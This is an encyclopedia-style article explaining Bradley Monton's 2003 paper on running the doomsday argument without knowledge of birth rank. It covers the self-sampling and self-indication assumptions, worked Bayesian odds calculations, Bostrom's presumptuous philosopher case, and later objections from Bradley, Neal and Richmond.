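# Monton's "The Doomsday Argument without Knowledge of Birth Rank" (2003)

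## The doomsday argument and the two assumptions in dispute

The doomsday argument uses probabilistic reasoning to purportedly show that humanity is more likely to die out soon than the ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and epidemics would suggest. It usually relies on the premise that roughly 60 billion humans were born before you. In *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2003), Bradley Monton, then a philosopher at the University of Kentucky, argues that someone with no idea how many humans came earlier could run the argument just as well.

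Monton's four-page paper, published in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003, is a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had attacked the best-known way of blocking the doomsday argument. This way of blocking it depends on a principle that Bostrom named the self-indication assumption. Bostrom objected that the principle goes badly wrong for people who do not know their place in the sequence of births. Monton reasons that this objection fails if the doomsday argument works for those people too.

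### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Take the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and multiply them by a ratio that measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other does:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence on hypothesis A ÷ probability of the evidence on hypothesis B)

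Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) gives an example with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You do not know which is which, so your prior odds that the left urn is the small one are 1 to 1. You then draw ball number 7 from the left urn. The probability of drawing number 7 is 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000,000 from the large one, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. The odds that the left urn is the small one are therefore now 100,000 to 1, a credence of 0.99999.

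Drawing ball 7 shifts the odds because that draw is far less probable if the left urn is the large one than if it is the small one. Its low probability in the large urn would not be evidence by itself, since any given ball is an improbable draw from a million. Any other number up to 10 would have shifted the odds equally, and a number above 10 would have proved that the left urn was the large one.

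### The Carter-Leslie argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler, set it out in print in 1989, by the account in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). (Richard Gott published a relative of the argument in 1993 that made no use of prior probabilities. Bostrom rejects it for that reason, and Monton's paper does not concern it.)

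In the Carter-Leslie argument people take the place of the balls, and the number on the ball becomes your birth rank, your position in the sequence of all human births. Monton takes over the figures in Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), where two hypotheses stand in for the whole range of possible futures:

- H1: 200 billion humans will ever have lived.
- H2: 200 trillion humans will ever have lived.

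Suppose that you have weighed the ordinary dangers and come out fairly optimistic, with a credence of 0.05 in H1 and 0.95 in H2. Those are odds of 1 to 19. Now take your birth rank into account. If H1 is true there are 200 billion ranks to occupy, and the probability that yours is the 60 billionth is 1/200 billion. If H2 is true it is 1/200 trillion. The first probability is 1,000 times the second, so the new odds are

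(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × 1,000 = 1,000 ÷ 19 ≈ 53 to 1 in favour of H1.

This converts to a credence of 1,000/1,019, so the probability of early extinction has risen from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent.

The calculation shifts your credence, but the result still depends on your prior. Someone whose prior for H1 was only one in a thousand would end up at about even odds. The exact rank matters little. If you knew only that you were among the first 200 billion humans, you would get the same 0.98, because being among them is certain on H1 and has a probability of 1/1,000 on H2.

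One might object that nobody ever discovers their birth rank as one discovers the number on a ball, since we have known roughly when we live for as long as we have known anything. Bostrom answered in 1996 with a thought experiment in which you have amnesia and sit in an isolation chamber with no idea of your rank. Learning that your rank was above 200 billion would rule out H1. If one result would lower your credence in H1, coherence requires that the opposite result raise it, so learning that your rank is below 200 billion must raise your credence in H1. By 2002 Bostrom was less sure that this would compel a sceptic, who would have to imagine having all of today's evidence about the threats to humanity without any idea of a birth rank. Bostrom had not found a convincing case of that kind.

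### The self-sampling assumption

The probabilities of 1/200 billion and 1/200 trillion come from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), not from Bayes' theorem. According to this assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from a set of observers, called your reference class.

SSA is compelling in easy cases. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, another chapter of Bostrom's book, describes a dungeon of one hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, but no prisoner can see the outside. Each should be 90 per cent confident of being in a blue cell, and if they all bet accordingly, ninety of them win. The same reasoning seems to work across time. In an example of Leslie's, three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand people receive one in a later century. If you have an emerald and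 do not know which century you live in, the sensible bet is the later one.

SSA is a rule about credence, so it doesn't require the prisoners to have been assigned to their cells at random. Even if deterministic laws had put them there when the universe began, 90 per cent would still be the right credence, as long as they could not work out their own position from those laws. Similarly, SSA doesn't require a physical process that randomly assigns souls to birth dates, which Bostrom calls a "time-traveling stork". The rule still applies when you know a great deal about yourself. A ball that you drew at random is still a random draw after you have read its number, which is why you can learn something about the urn from it.

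The dungeon has a hundred prisoners whatever happens, but in the doomsday case the total number of observers depends on whether H1 or H2 is true. Most of the controversy over SSA concerns cases like the second, where the total varies between hypotheses.

The doomsday argument also depends on who belongs in the reference class. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will exist for exactly as long as humanity does. Applying the argument to this group and to the whole species will give you different answers about when humanity ends, even if you start from the same prior. Leslie thought the choice of class harmless because one could adjust the priors to fit it. Bostrom replied that the priors are not free to be adjusted because they come from evidence about wars and asteroids. A sufficiently contrived class, such as everyone born on your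 own birthday or after 2002, would have led you to expect the end of the world in early 2003. The standard example uses all humans who ever live, and Monton assumes the same class in his figures.

### The self-indication assumption

Under SSA alone, your existence does not favour H2 over H1, since both include many observers. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes your existence a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, in proportion to their number.

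Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, illustrates the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. On tails God creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are in one of the rooms but have not seen its number. Leslie and Bostrom would put the chance of tails at 1/2, and would become 99 per cent confident of heads on learning that your room is among the first ten. Olum would start 99 per cent confident of tails, because a hundred times as many people could be you if the coin landed tails, and would return to 1/2 on learning the same thing.

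If God had created both groups, everyone would agree with Olum's figures. The dispute is over whether people who only might have existed should count in the same way as people who do. Olum argues that they should by comparing two ways of running the experiment with human subjects. If the experimenter picks subjects at random from a large pool, your being in a room is evidence for tails. If she guarantees you a place however the coin falls, it is not evidence either way. Leslie and Bostrom's figures fit the guarantee. But heads leaves room for only ten people, so if the coin lands tails, at most ten of the thousand occupants can have been guaranteed a place, yet all thousand are supposed to reason alike. This is a serious objection, but it persuades only readers who already accept that coming into existence resembles selection from a pool. Leslie did not accept this. It seemed wrong to him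 to treat us as though we had once been "immaterial souls" waiting for bodies, with a better chance of getting one the more bodies there were to be.

### How the two shifts cancel

There are 1,000 times as many humans on H2 as on H1, so SIA multiplies the odds of H2 over H1 by 1,000, and learning your birth rank divides them by 1,000.

| What you take into account | Odds, H1 to H2 | Credence in H1 |
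|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence about threats | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |
| The same, plus birth rank (the doomsday argument) | 1,000 to 19 | about 0.98 |
| The same, plus SIA but no birth rank | 1 to 19,000 | about 0.00005 |
| The same, plus SIA and birth rank | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |

The match does not depend on these figures. For a hypothesis with N humans in total, SIA multiplies your credence by N, and SSA gives any particular birth rank a probability of 1/N. The product is always 1, so learning your rank only rules out totals smaller than that rank.

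Monton calls this "Dieks's reply", after Dennis Dieks, whose 1992 paper *Doomsday – Or: The Dangers of Statistics* introduced the idea that a long-lived species offers more chances to exist. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, an annotated bibliography from the Anthropic Preprint Archive, Dieks did not explain the idea very clearly there or show by calculation that the cancellation is exact. The label is a little awkward, since the same bibliography describes Dieks as a closet supporter of SIA who would vigorously deny it. Dieks (2001) calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective". In *Reasoning about the future* (2007), he holds that it is a mistake to assume that our ordinary probability judgements leave out our place in history.

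Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, supplied the missing proof and illustrated it with an analogy. In the analogy, you pick one house at random from all the houses on a short road and a long road, so it is probably on the long road. If you then learn that it is the third house from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has exactly one such house. They concluded that the doomsday correction is needed if you start from a probability that already takes your existence into account, but is superfluous if you start from the probability that a history of a certain length occurs at all. They thought the second starting point more basic, but did not claim to have shown that the doomsday argument is absolutely wrong.

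Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, reached the cancellation through the problem of old evidence, the puzzle of how something you have always known can support a hypothesis. They separated two such facts: that you exist, which favours later doom, and that you exist *now*, which favours sooner doom. Olum's paper, published in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2002, added a sustained defence of SIA itself, including the argument about guaranteed places.

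By then both sides agreed on the algebra. Bostrom's *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* (2002), also a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, goes through the calculation and grants that the two effects cancel precisely, but still rejects SIA because the two shifts draw on different evidence. Applying SIA requires knowing only that you exist, while applying the doomsday argument seems to require knowing your birth rank, which you may well not know. If there are other intelligent species in the cosmos, nobody on Earth has any idea of their rank among all observers. Bostrom argues that for someone in that position nothing offsets SIA, leaving "a raw bias towards populous worlds" strong enough for a presumptuous philosopher to settle a question of physics without an experiment. Monton agrees that such a philosopher would be unreasonable, but denies that the doomsday shift needs a birth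 rank, since knowing that you are alone at a certain address at a certain minute would serve as well.

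## Monton's argument, step by step

In the standard argument, exactly one person holds any given birth rank whether H1 or H2 is true, so that person is 1,000 times as likely to be you on H1 as on H2. Monton looks for another property that would have the same effect for someone who doesn't know their rank. You have to know that you have the property, and the expected number of people who have it must be the same on H1 as on H2. Monton thinks that everyone has properties like this. The paper's example, property k, is being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, from 20:41 to 20:42 GMT on 9 April 2002. You could know that you have property k without knowing whether a thousand people or a hundred billion had lived before you.

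### Property k in place of birth rank

Put yourself in Monton's place, alone at that address. The argument then runs:

1. H1 and H2 imply the same number of humans on Earth during that minute.
2. You know that you have property k.
3. Learning K, the proposition that someone has property k, does not change your credences in H1 and H2.
4. By SSA, the probability of M, the proposition "I have property k", is 1/200 billion on H1 and 1/200 trillion on H2.
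5. Your credence in H1 should therefore rise from 0.05 to 0.98, just as it does when you use your birth rank.

Unlike the usual doomsday argument, Monton's makes an assumption about the population during a particular minute. Monton gives two reasons for thinking this assumption harmless. First, if H1 and H2 implied different populations for a minute in 2002, one of them could in principle easily be refuted by checking population figures, a point Monton credits to Dieks. Second, the hypotheses stand for an early and a late end to humanity, so they are supposed to differ over how many people will live in the distant future, not over how many have lived up to now.

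K is something that anyone could learn, for instance by watching the building from across the street. Before 20:42 Monton did not know it. To work out what difference it makes, Monton uses an earlier credence function, Pr*, which describes what you believed before you learned K. Your present credence function, Pr, is the old one updated on K. For any proposition A,

Pr(A) = Pr*(A | K).

If K were more probable on one hypothesis than on the other, this update would already have shifted your credences. But H1 and H2 put the same number of people on Earth in that minute, so Monton takes it to be reasonable that neither makes it any likelier that one of them was alone at 323 Main Street:

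Pr*(K | H1) = Pr*(K | H2) = Pr*(K).

The ratio in Bayes' theorem is then 1, and you still have a credence of 0.05 in H1 and 0.95 in H2.

M does shift your credences in H1 and H2. At most one person can be alone at an address during a given minute, so once you know K, you know that exactly one human in history has property k. By SSA, this person is 1,000 times as likely to be you on H1 as on H2, so your credence in H1 becomes 0.98, as it did with birth rank. The calculation doesn't require you to know how many people came before you.

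### Why K and M have to be separate

Learning that somebody has a property can support one hypothesis, while learning that you are that person supports the other. Suppose that k were a genetic mutation so rare that probably nobody would ever have it, even if H2 were true. There would be 1,000 times as many births on H2 in which the mutation could occur, so learning that someone had it would multiply the odds of H2 by about 1,000. Learning that this person was you would then multiply the odds of H1 by about 1,000, and the two shifts would cancel. With the address in Lexington, K has no effect on the odds, so nothing offsets the shift from M.

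Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, separates the same two kinds of evidence to solve a problem in cosmology. If the universe is big enough, someone will make each possible observation, including mistaken ones. Even a theory with the wrong value for the gravitational constant then predicts that somebody will observe the value that we observe. Our observing that value can still count against the theory, although the fact that somebody observed it can't. Bostrom uses SSA to set the probability of our making an observation equal to the expected fraction of all observers who make it. Monton's likelihoods for M follow the same rule.

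The rule also covers properties that many people share. If you expect n people to have a property on a hypothesis with N people in total, the probability that you have it is n/N. When n is the same on both hypotheses, it drops out of the comparison:

(n ÷ 200 billion) ÷ (n ÷ 200 trillion) = 1,000.

About 6 billion people were alive in April 2002. The probability of being one of them is 0.03 on H1 and 0.00003 on H2, which gives the same factor of 1,000 as being alone at 323 Main Street. A narrower description of yourself lowers both probabilities without changing their ratio. Being left-handed would give no shift if a tenth of all people are left-handed however many there are, because n then grows in proportion to N and the probability is 1/10 on both hypotheses.

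Monton arrived at the condition on n in two stages. The draft of September 2001, which used the example of an office in Lexington's Patterson Office Tower on 15 August of that year, required the total number of people with the property to be the same on H1 and H2. But neither hypothesis settles whether anybody was alone in a certain office on a certain afternoon, so you can compare only the expected number in advance. If there was one chance in a hundred that someone would be alone there, the expected number is 0.01 on either hypothesis. The published text includes the word "expected", which makes the condition fit the example.

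### The presumptuous philosopher

The second half of Monton's paper turns to Bostrom's objection to SIA. Bostrom imagines that in the year 2100 physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. According to T1, the universe is very large and contains 10²⁴ observers. According to T2, it is even larger and contains 10³⁶. Theoretical considerations, which Bostrom calls "super-duper symmetry", favour neither theory, so the physicists give each a credence of one half. They are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1, so by SIA the philosopher's own existence makes T2 a trillion times more likely.

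Bostrom devised the story to stop people from accepting SIA because it seems right in easier cases. One such case, which he calls Incubator, closely resembles Olum's story of the coin and the numbered rooms, and a reader might be willing to apply SIA there. But Bostrom could find no relevant difference between the coin and the physicists' theories, so anyone who would not let the philosopher cancel the experiment should not use SIA on the coin either.

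In Monton's version of the story, nobody knows their birth rank, even approximately. Bostrom did not say this in 2001, but it is a fair reading. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, a reply to Olum that directly follows Monton's paper in the same issue, Bostrom and Ćirković ask the reader to suppose that the philosopher and the physicists have no clue about their position among all observers in the cosmos. The relevant position is among all observers, not just humans, because T1 and T2 are about the total number of observers.

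### Olum's two answers

Olum had already tried to answer the objection, first by accepting that the philosopher is right. Suppose physicists agreed on a single theory in which many universes exist, some a trillion times larger than others, and wanted to know which kind we live in. Nearly all observers would be in the large ones, so we should be almost certain that we are too. Olum treats possible observers like actual ones, so he reaches the same verdict when physicists must choose between two theories and only one of the universes exists. That verdict holds only if T1 and T2 are about equally likely before anyone considers the number of observers.

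Olum's other answer is that perhaps they should not be equally likely. Suppose a crank believes that every planet has 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ copies of itself on "other planes", and every reputable scientist thinks the theory is garbage. The crank can reply that the chance of all the scientists being wrong is small but surely greater than one in 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, and that SIA favours theories with more observers by enough to outweigh it. To resist this, you must start with a credence in the theory even smaller than one in 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰.

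Olum defends being so confident that a theory is false by arguing that we need similar confidence in cases that have nothing to do with counting observers. Suppose a stranger offers to give you $10 tomorrow if you hand over $1 today. If you refuse and want to maximise your expected winnings, you must think the chance of being paid is below one in ten. You would also refuse if the stranger promised $10 million, so you must put that chance below one in 10 million. Your credence has to fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises, or you would accept the offer once the sum was big enough. If a theory's prior probability likewise falls in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, T2 starts out a trillion times less likely than T1. SIA then brings the two back to even odds, and other considerations can decide between them.

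Monton objects that this second answer changes the story. Bostrom stipulated that the physicists are indifferent between T1 and T2 before they take SIA into account. If their credence in T2 starts at one in a trillion instead, Olum is describing different physicists, and he can answer the original scenario only by agreeing with the philosopher. The objection seems right. Olum might reply that no sensible physicist would be indifferent, but he would need an independent reason to distrust large universes, and he says only that it is "possible" that one should.

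Bostrom and Ćirković looked for such a reason and did not find one. Scientists use Occam's razor, the obvious candidate, against unnecessary assumptions and mechanisms, not unnecessary matter. Cosmologists are not reluctant to suppose that the universe is enormous, and many think it is infinite.

They also constructed a sequel in which a prejudice against large universes would not help. By 2200 the physicists are choosing between two new theories, T3 and T4, which agree about the size of the cosmos, but observers are a trillion times denser on T4. The philosopher therefore starts with odds of a trillion to one in favour of T4, bets $10,000 against $1,000 that the experiment will favour it, and loses. The result has one chance in a million of being misleading, so it multiplies the odds of T3 by about a million. The philosopher still thinks T3 has only one chance in a million and takes the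 same bet again. Olum could avoid this by penalising theories for their number of observers instead of their size, but that would look very much like a device for undoing SIA.

Monton's 2001 draft contained none of this. It did not mention Olum, and in it Monton described Bostrom's scenario without saying whether the philosopher was being unreasonable. In the published text Monton sides with Bostrom and calls the philosopher's position "completely unreasonable". Monton could therefore no longer use Olum's first answer and had to show that a believer in SIA need not agree with the philosopher.

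### Monton's own answer

Monton replies that the physicists can apply the doomsday argument to T1 and T2 without knowing their birth ranks. They need a region of space and time in which both theories imply the same number of observers. Monton does not name one, but he suggests choosing a region where any disagreement would be easy to check against population figures, as with the minute in 2002. Each physicist then picks a property like k within that region, such as being alone in a certain laboratory at a certain time.

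Learning that someone has the property favours neither theory. Under SSA, the probability that this person is you is 1/10²⁴ on T1 and 1/10³⁶ on T2, so learning that it is you multiplies the odds of T1 by 10¹². SIA multiplies the odds of T2 by the same factor.

| What the physicists take into account | Odds, T1 to T2 | Credence in T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical considerations only | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
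| The same, plus SIA | 1 to 10¹² | about 10⁻¹² |
| The same, plus property k but not SIA | 10¹² to 1 | almost 1 |
| The same, plus SIA and property k | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

The physicists return to their original probabilities and have every reason to run the experiment. No one had to adjust the priors, so Monton avoids the objection to Olum's second answer. The calculation also doesn't depend on the size of the universe, so the same reply would work for T3 and T4, provided those theories also agree about the number of observers in a suitable region.

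Olum and Bostrom disagreed about SIA, but both assumed that anyone who accepts it must agree with the philosopher once the priors are equal. Olum therefore accepted the philosopher's conclusion along with SIA, while Bostrom rejected SIA because he found the conclusion absurd. Monton rejects their shared assumption. In his view, the philosopher's mistake is to count "I exist" as evidence but ignore everything else one knows about oneself. A person who can walk into a laboratory and interrupt an experiment knows which laboratory it is and what day it is, and if Monton is right, that knowledge shifts the odds back by a factor of a trillion.

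Extending the doomsday argument to more cases helps Monton defeat it, because SIA can cancel a doomsday shift only where there is one, and Bostrom's objection depended on finding a case with no such shift. Monton's reply also turns the charge of presumption against anyone who accepts the argument from property k but rejects SIA. As the table's third row shows, that person should be a trillion times more confident of T1 than of T2, and would see as little need for the experiment as Bostrom's philosopher does.

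Monton concludes that the scenario does not show SIA to be unreasonable, and that Dieks's reply to the doomsday argument is "unrefuted". Bostrom and Ćirković, who had seen the paper before it came out, said in a footnote that they disagreed but lacked the space for a detailed analysis.

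## Does the argument rely on birth rank after all?

Darren Bradley defends Bostrom against Monton in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* (2005). He argues that anyone who knows they have property k also has "implicit knowledge of birth rank", and that this knowledge produces the doomsday shift. If he is right, Monton has only restated the standard doomsday argument, and people who really don't know their rank still have nothing to offset the effect of SIA.

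### What property k gives away

Bradley starts from Monton's condition that K must not favour either hypothesis. Richmond (2008), in *Doomsday, Bishop Ussher and simulated worlds*, reports Bradley's example of a property that fails this condition. Learning that there was a 500th president of the United States should make you more confident of H2, because the country would need a long future to have that many presidents. To avoid this, k has to be a property that somebody has even if the population is small. But then anyone who has k belongs to the smaller population, and so knows their approximate birth rank.

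With Monton's figures, someone who doesn't know their birth rank still knows that they are among the first 200 billion humans, and that alone produces the full shift in probability. Learning that they are the only person at 323 Main Street doesn't shift the probabilities further, because the probability of being that one person among the first 200 billion is the same on both hypotheses.

A simpler case helps show when this diagnosis is right. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with 10 numbered rooms and one with 1,000. Each room holds one person, who can see the colour of the walls but not the number on the door. Exactly one room is red, and you are in it.

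If the red room is always one of the first ten, Bradley is right. Your probability of being in it is 1/10 in the small world and 1/1,000 in the large one, so the odds move to 100 to 1 in favour of the small world. But learning only that you were in one of the first ten rooms would have given you the same odds, so the colour adds no further evidence about which world you are in.

Now suppose that the red room could be anywhere, so that in the large world it is as likely to be room 738 as room 7. The probabilities are still 1/10 and 1/1,000, and the odds still move to 100 to 1, but you can no longer infer from the colour which part of the large world you would be in. You still become about 99 per cent confident that your number is ten or lower, but only because you are now confident that there are just ten rooms. If you then saw a 7 on the door, the odds would rise again, to 10,000 to 1. When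 the red room had to be among the first ten, seeing the 7 would have made no difference.

So a doomsday shift can occur without knowledge of rank. Bradley allows for an exception when he says that the argument requires such knowledge "provided we don't have certain specific information about the future". The case in which the red room could be anywhere seems to fall under this exception. If people fill the rooms in numerical order, the person in the red room knows that no later room will be red, however many there are. We rarely know anything like this about human history. A property that includes a date cannot recur, but from the date you also know that you came before everyone born later.

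Monton's example is therefore closer to the case where the red room is among the first ten. He assumes that H1 and H2 agree about how many people have lived up to now, so everyone alive in April 2002 is among the first 200 billion on either hypothesis. Even if you know nothing else about your rank, you know that fewer than 200 billion people came before you. So the example doesn't quite show that the shift occurs "regardless of whether one has any knowledge of one's birth rank", as Monton says it does.

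However, the calculation requires the hypotheses to agree only about one minute, so Monton could drop the rest of the shared past. Bradley's step from "I belong to the smaller population" to "I came early" works only if the smaller population is the first part of the larger one. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives an example in which it might not be. You know no archaeology, and so have little idea of your rank, but you know that you are one of the roughly one billion people born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first moon landing. The probability of being one of them is 1/200 if 200 billion people ever live and 1/200,000 if 200 trillion do. These differ by the usual factor of 1,000, even though most of the 200 trillion might have lived before you.

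Neal concludes that the only role of birth rank is to define a group that you know you belong to and whose size you know. The order need not be chronological. In another of Neal's examples, you live in a village of about 100 people that you know is the highest in the world, and you have no idea whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. By doomsday reasoning, you should favour the smaller figure by a factor of a thousand because you are so near the top. Neal presents these cases as reasons to distrust the doomsday argument, but they also support Monton's claim that other properties can replace rank.

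A later work by Bradley, the doctoral dissertation *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs* (2007), supports the same conclusion. It explains the doomsday shift with a row of boxes of which only one can be grey. The more boxes there are, the smaller the proportion that is grey, so evidence of greyness favours the hypothesis with fewer boxes. This explanation doesn't depend on where in the row the grey box is.

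### Moving the goalposts

Bradley makes a different charge in a footnote in the dissertation. He says Monton's argument is very similar to a fallacy he calls the Moving Goalposts Doomsday Argument.

Suppose you are about to learn your birth rank. Call it r, whatever it turns out to be, and consider the hypotheses that there will be r + 1 people in total and that there will be r + 2. If you treat yourself as a random member of each population, the probability of having rank r is 1/(r + 1) on the first hypothesis and 1/(r + 2) on the second. The first probability is larger for every r, so learning your rank seems bound to favor the smaller population.

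The mistake is to treat yourself as a random member of populations whose sizes are defined by your own birth rank, r. With r + 1 people, one person always comes after you, so you cannot be the last. With r + 2 people, you cannot be either of the last two. Once you remove the places you could not occupy, the same number remain on both hypotheses, so learning your rank favours neither. Bradley compares the totals to a carrot dangling in front of a donkey, because they increase with your rank.

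Monton's instructions make this mistake easy. He tells readers to choose hypotheses that agree about the population up to now, and "now" depends on who is reading. Someone in the year 9000 would choose hypotheses that agree up to the year 9000. If everyone did this, nobody could discover that they were one of the extra people who exist only if the larger hypothesis is true. But Monton's H1 and H2 have fixed totals, and the 300 billionth human would find that H1 was false. Monton's argument avoids the fallacy as long as you choose the totals without regard to your own position.

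Bostrom and Monton consider only totals at least as large as your rank. Bradley also objects to this, but his objection fails. Suppose that totals of one, two and three people are equally likely and you learn that you are person 2. If you first discard the total of one, the other two rise from 1/3 to 1/2 each, and your rank then favours the total of two over the total of three. Bradley says that this counts the same evidence twice in favour of the total of two. But the odds between two and three are 3 to 2 whether or not you discard the total of one first.

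### Everyone comes from somewhere

Bostrom's own reply to Monton is a parenthetical note in the annotated bibliography *The Doomsday Argument*. It concerns T1 and T2, the cosmological theories in the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Bostrom denies that coming from Earth, or from whatever region Monton has in mind, is a reason to favour T1 unless that origin is special in some way. Every observer has an origin of this kind, he argues, so if merely having one supported T1, all observers ought to favour T1 no matter what they had seen.

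A shift that everyone can foresee is suspect because your present credence in a hypothesis must equal the average of the credences you might have after looking, weighted by how likely each result is. If every possible result would raise your credence, you should have raised it already. The standard doomsday argument is consistent with this rule. Before you learn your rank, under SSA, you have only about a 5 per cent chance of being among the first 200 billion humans. If you are, your credence in H1 rises from 0.05 to 0.98, and if you aren't, it drops to zero, so the weighted average is 0.05.

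The numbered rooms can illustrate when a region is "special" in the way Bostrom requires. Suppose each room is painted a different shade, and the large world uses all thousand shades in a catalogue. If the small world always uses the first ten, then seeing one of those ten favours the small world by 100 to 1, and seeing any other shade rules out the small world. Some people get evidence for the small world and others get evidence against it, as the rule requires.

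Now suppose that the small world's ten shades are drawn from the catalogue at random, and that your walls are teal. The large world is certain to have a teal room, but the small world has a 1/100 chance of having one, so the existence of a teal room favours the large world by 100 to 1. Given that a teal room exists, the probability that you are the person in it is 1/10 in the small world and 1/1,000 in the large one, which favours the small world by 100 to 1. These two shifts have to cancel, because everyone has a room of some shade and could have reasoned in the same way.

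Step 3 of Monton's argument is that learning K, that someone has property k, favours neither hypothesis. This is true of the fixed shades but false of the random ones. It is also plausible for H1 and H2, which concern a single species and a street that exists under both hypotheses. T1 and T2 are different, because a theory of everything would not normally mention Earth. Neal observes that a larger universe is more likely to contain a galactic neighbourhood that matches the one we see. The same should hold for a laboratory like the one where a physicist is standing, which casts doubt on step 3 for T1 and T2.

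To apply Neal's observation to Monton's case, we can describe k without names, as being alone in a laboratory of a certain kind on a planet of a certain kind. If each observer has one chance in 10⁴⁰ of fitting this description, the probability that somebody fits it is about 10⁻¹⁶ on T1 and 10⁻⁴ on T2, so K favours T2 by a trillion to one. Learning that you are the person who fits it favours T1 by the same factor, so the two cancel and nothing offsets SIA's shift towards T2. With a vaguer description, which each observer has one chance in 10²⁰ of fitting, somebody almost certainly fits it on either theory, but your chance of fitting it is 10⁻²⁰ on both. In either case the philosopher remains a trillion times more confident of T2.

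Monton could reply that the physicists know their laboratory exists, so their even odds between T1 and T2 already take K into account. This would rescue the calculation with the more detailed description. But if K favours T2 by a trillion to one and the odds are even after considering K, the odds beforehand must have been a trillion to one in favour of T1. This is the prejudice against large universes that Olum proposed, and Monton rejected it because it changed Bostrom's story. Bostrom's physicists are indifferent because theoretical considerations favour neither theory, which suggests that their odds were even before they considered K.

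Monton's answer does work when two theories agree about a particular place and differ only about what lies elsewhere. Neal discusses a theory from 1983 on which planets like Earth can form only in a narrow region of the galaxy, containing perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of it. The rival theory is that they can form anywhere. Suppose we knew that our galaxy was a rare exception in which, on both theories, such planets could form anywhere. SIA would favour the rival theory because it implies more observers overall. But you are more likely to find yourself in the exceptional galaxy if the others are nearly empty, which cancels the effect of SIA exactly as Monton says. To use the same answer against the presumptuous philosopher, Monton would need a reason to think that T1 and T2 agree about our region, including whether it exists at all.

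### A short past as well as a short future

Richmond argues that Monton faces a dilemma even if Bradley's objection fails. The dilemma adapts a parody of the doomsday argument from Chambers's *Do Doomsday's Proponents Think We Were Born Yesterday?* (2001). Chambers argues that if doomsday reasoning shows that we have underestimated the chance of humanity ending soon, it also shows that we have underestimated the chance that humanity began recently. He calls this the Ussherian Corollary, after the bishop who dated the Creation to 4004 BC.

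Richmond thinks the parody fails against the standard argument because we have evidence about the past, such as radiocarbon dates, that we lack about the future. To make the two cases alike, we would need "census-returns from the future". The argument also only multiplies the odds you start with. If you begin at a billion to one against a recent Creation, a factor of a thousand in its favour leaves you at a million to one against.

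It would also be a mistake to discard good evidence just to make our own position seem more probable. Richmond illustrates this with Tobias Swinden, who argued in 1714 that Hell is inside the Sun and holds at least a hundred billion souls. About six billion people were alive on Earth when Richmond was writing, so on Swinden's figure a random soul would be about 94 per cent likely to be in Hell. But we could apply that probability to ourselves only by ignoring most of what we believe about where we are.

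Monton's argument is more vulnerable to the parody because it is supposed to work for people who know nothing about their birth rank. Being alone at 323 Main Street is more probable if few people ever live, whether that is because few came before you or because few will come after. To rule out a short past, you need evidence about how many people have already lived, and you can infer your approximate rank from that evidence. Richmond therefore concludes that Monton must either use birth-rank data or accept that humanity is probably young. Monton does say that the past is the same under H1 and H2, but Richmond calls this "a stipulation, not an evidence-driven requirement".

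To judge the dilemma, suppose you don't know how many people lived before you or will live after you. Each number could be 100 billion or 100 trillion, and the four combinations are equally likely. The last column gives your credences after you learn that you have property k and update using SSA alone.

| People before you | People after you | Total | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
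| 100 billion | 100 billion | 200 billion | 0.25 | 0.995 |
| 100 billion | 100 trillion | 100.1 trillion | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 100 trillion | 100 billion | 100.1 trillion | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.25 | 0.001 |

Your credence in a short future rises from 0.5 to 0.997, and so does your credence in a short past. Richmond is right about the symmetry, and Monton's stipulation doesn't remove it. Monton may choose to compare only hypotheses that share a past, but someone who knows nothing about the past has no reason to ignore the others.

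The figures also support part of Bradley's case. If archaeologists told you that 100 billion people had lived before you, the odds of a short future would be about 500 to 1. If they said 100 trillion, the odds would be only about 2 to 1, because even a long future would just double the total. Property k is evidence about how many people ever live, and what it implies about the future depends on what you believe about the past.

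Yet Monton may have no reason to mind accepting a short past. In replying to Chambers, Richmond grants that people who were equally uncertain about the past and the future might find the two arguments equally good, but says that this need not cast doubt on the doomsday argument for us. Someone who knows nothing about their birth rank is in that position. The conclusion that humanity is young sounds absurd to us because we have archaeological knowledge that this person lacks.

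The same symmetry appears without property k. Neal imagines that an asteroid is about to kill everyone, so you know you are among the last seven billion people to die. Doomsday reasoning then implies that you should suspect fewer people have lived than historians believe. Neal counts this against doomsday reasoning in general.

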